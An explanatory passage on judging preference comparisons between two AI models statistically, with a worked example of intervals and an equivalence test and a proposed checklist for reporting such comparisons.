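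> Customers showed no clear preference between A and B on a random sample of their own recent requests. B won 51.3% of 1,190 decisive judgments, and another 510 were ties. The 95% interval for B's margin is −0.017 to 0.043. An equivalence test at the 5% level shows that the margin is smaller than 0.05, the lead that would have justified B's higher price, so the firm will keep A.

If B had won 655 of the 1,190, the observed margin would have been 0.050 and the interval 0.020 to 0.080. The verdict should be that customers prefer B, but that the lead may be too small to justify the price.

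Singh and Kotawala each propose a short reporting standard for accuracy comparisons. Adapted to preferences, they suggest that a reader should be able to find:

- the exact versions of both models, where the prompts came from and who judged the answers
- the target margin or tolerance, the reason for it, and confirmation that the team set it in advance
- the number of wins for each model and of ties, with the number of different prompts and judges
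- the interval for the margin, and how it allows for repeated prompts or judges
- the minimum detectable margin, with its false-alarm rate and power
- how many pairs of models the team compared, how often it checked the results, and any correction it made
- the individual judgments, so that others can repeat the analysis.
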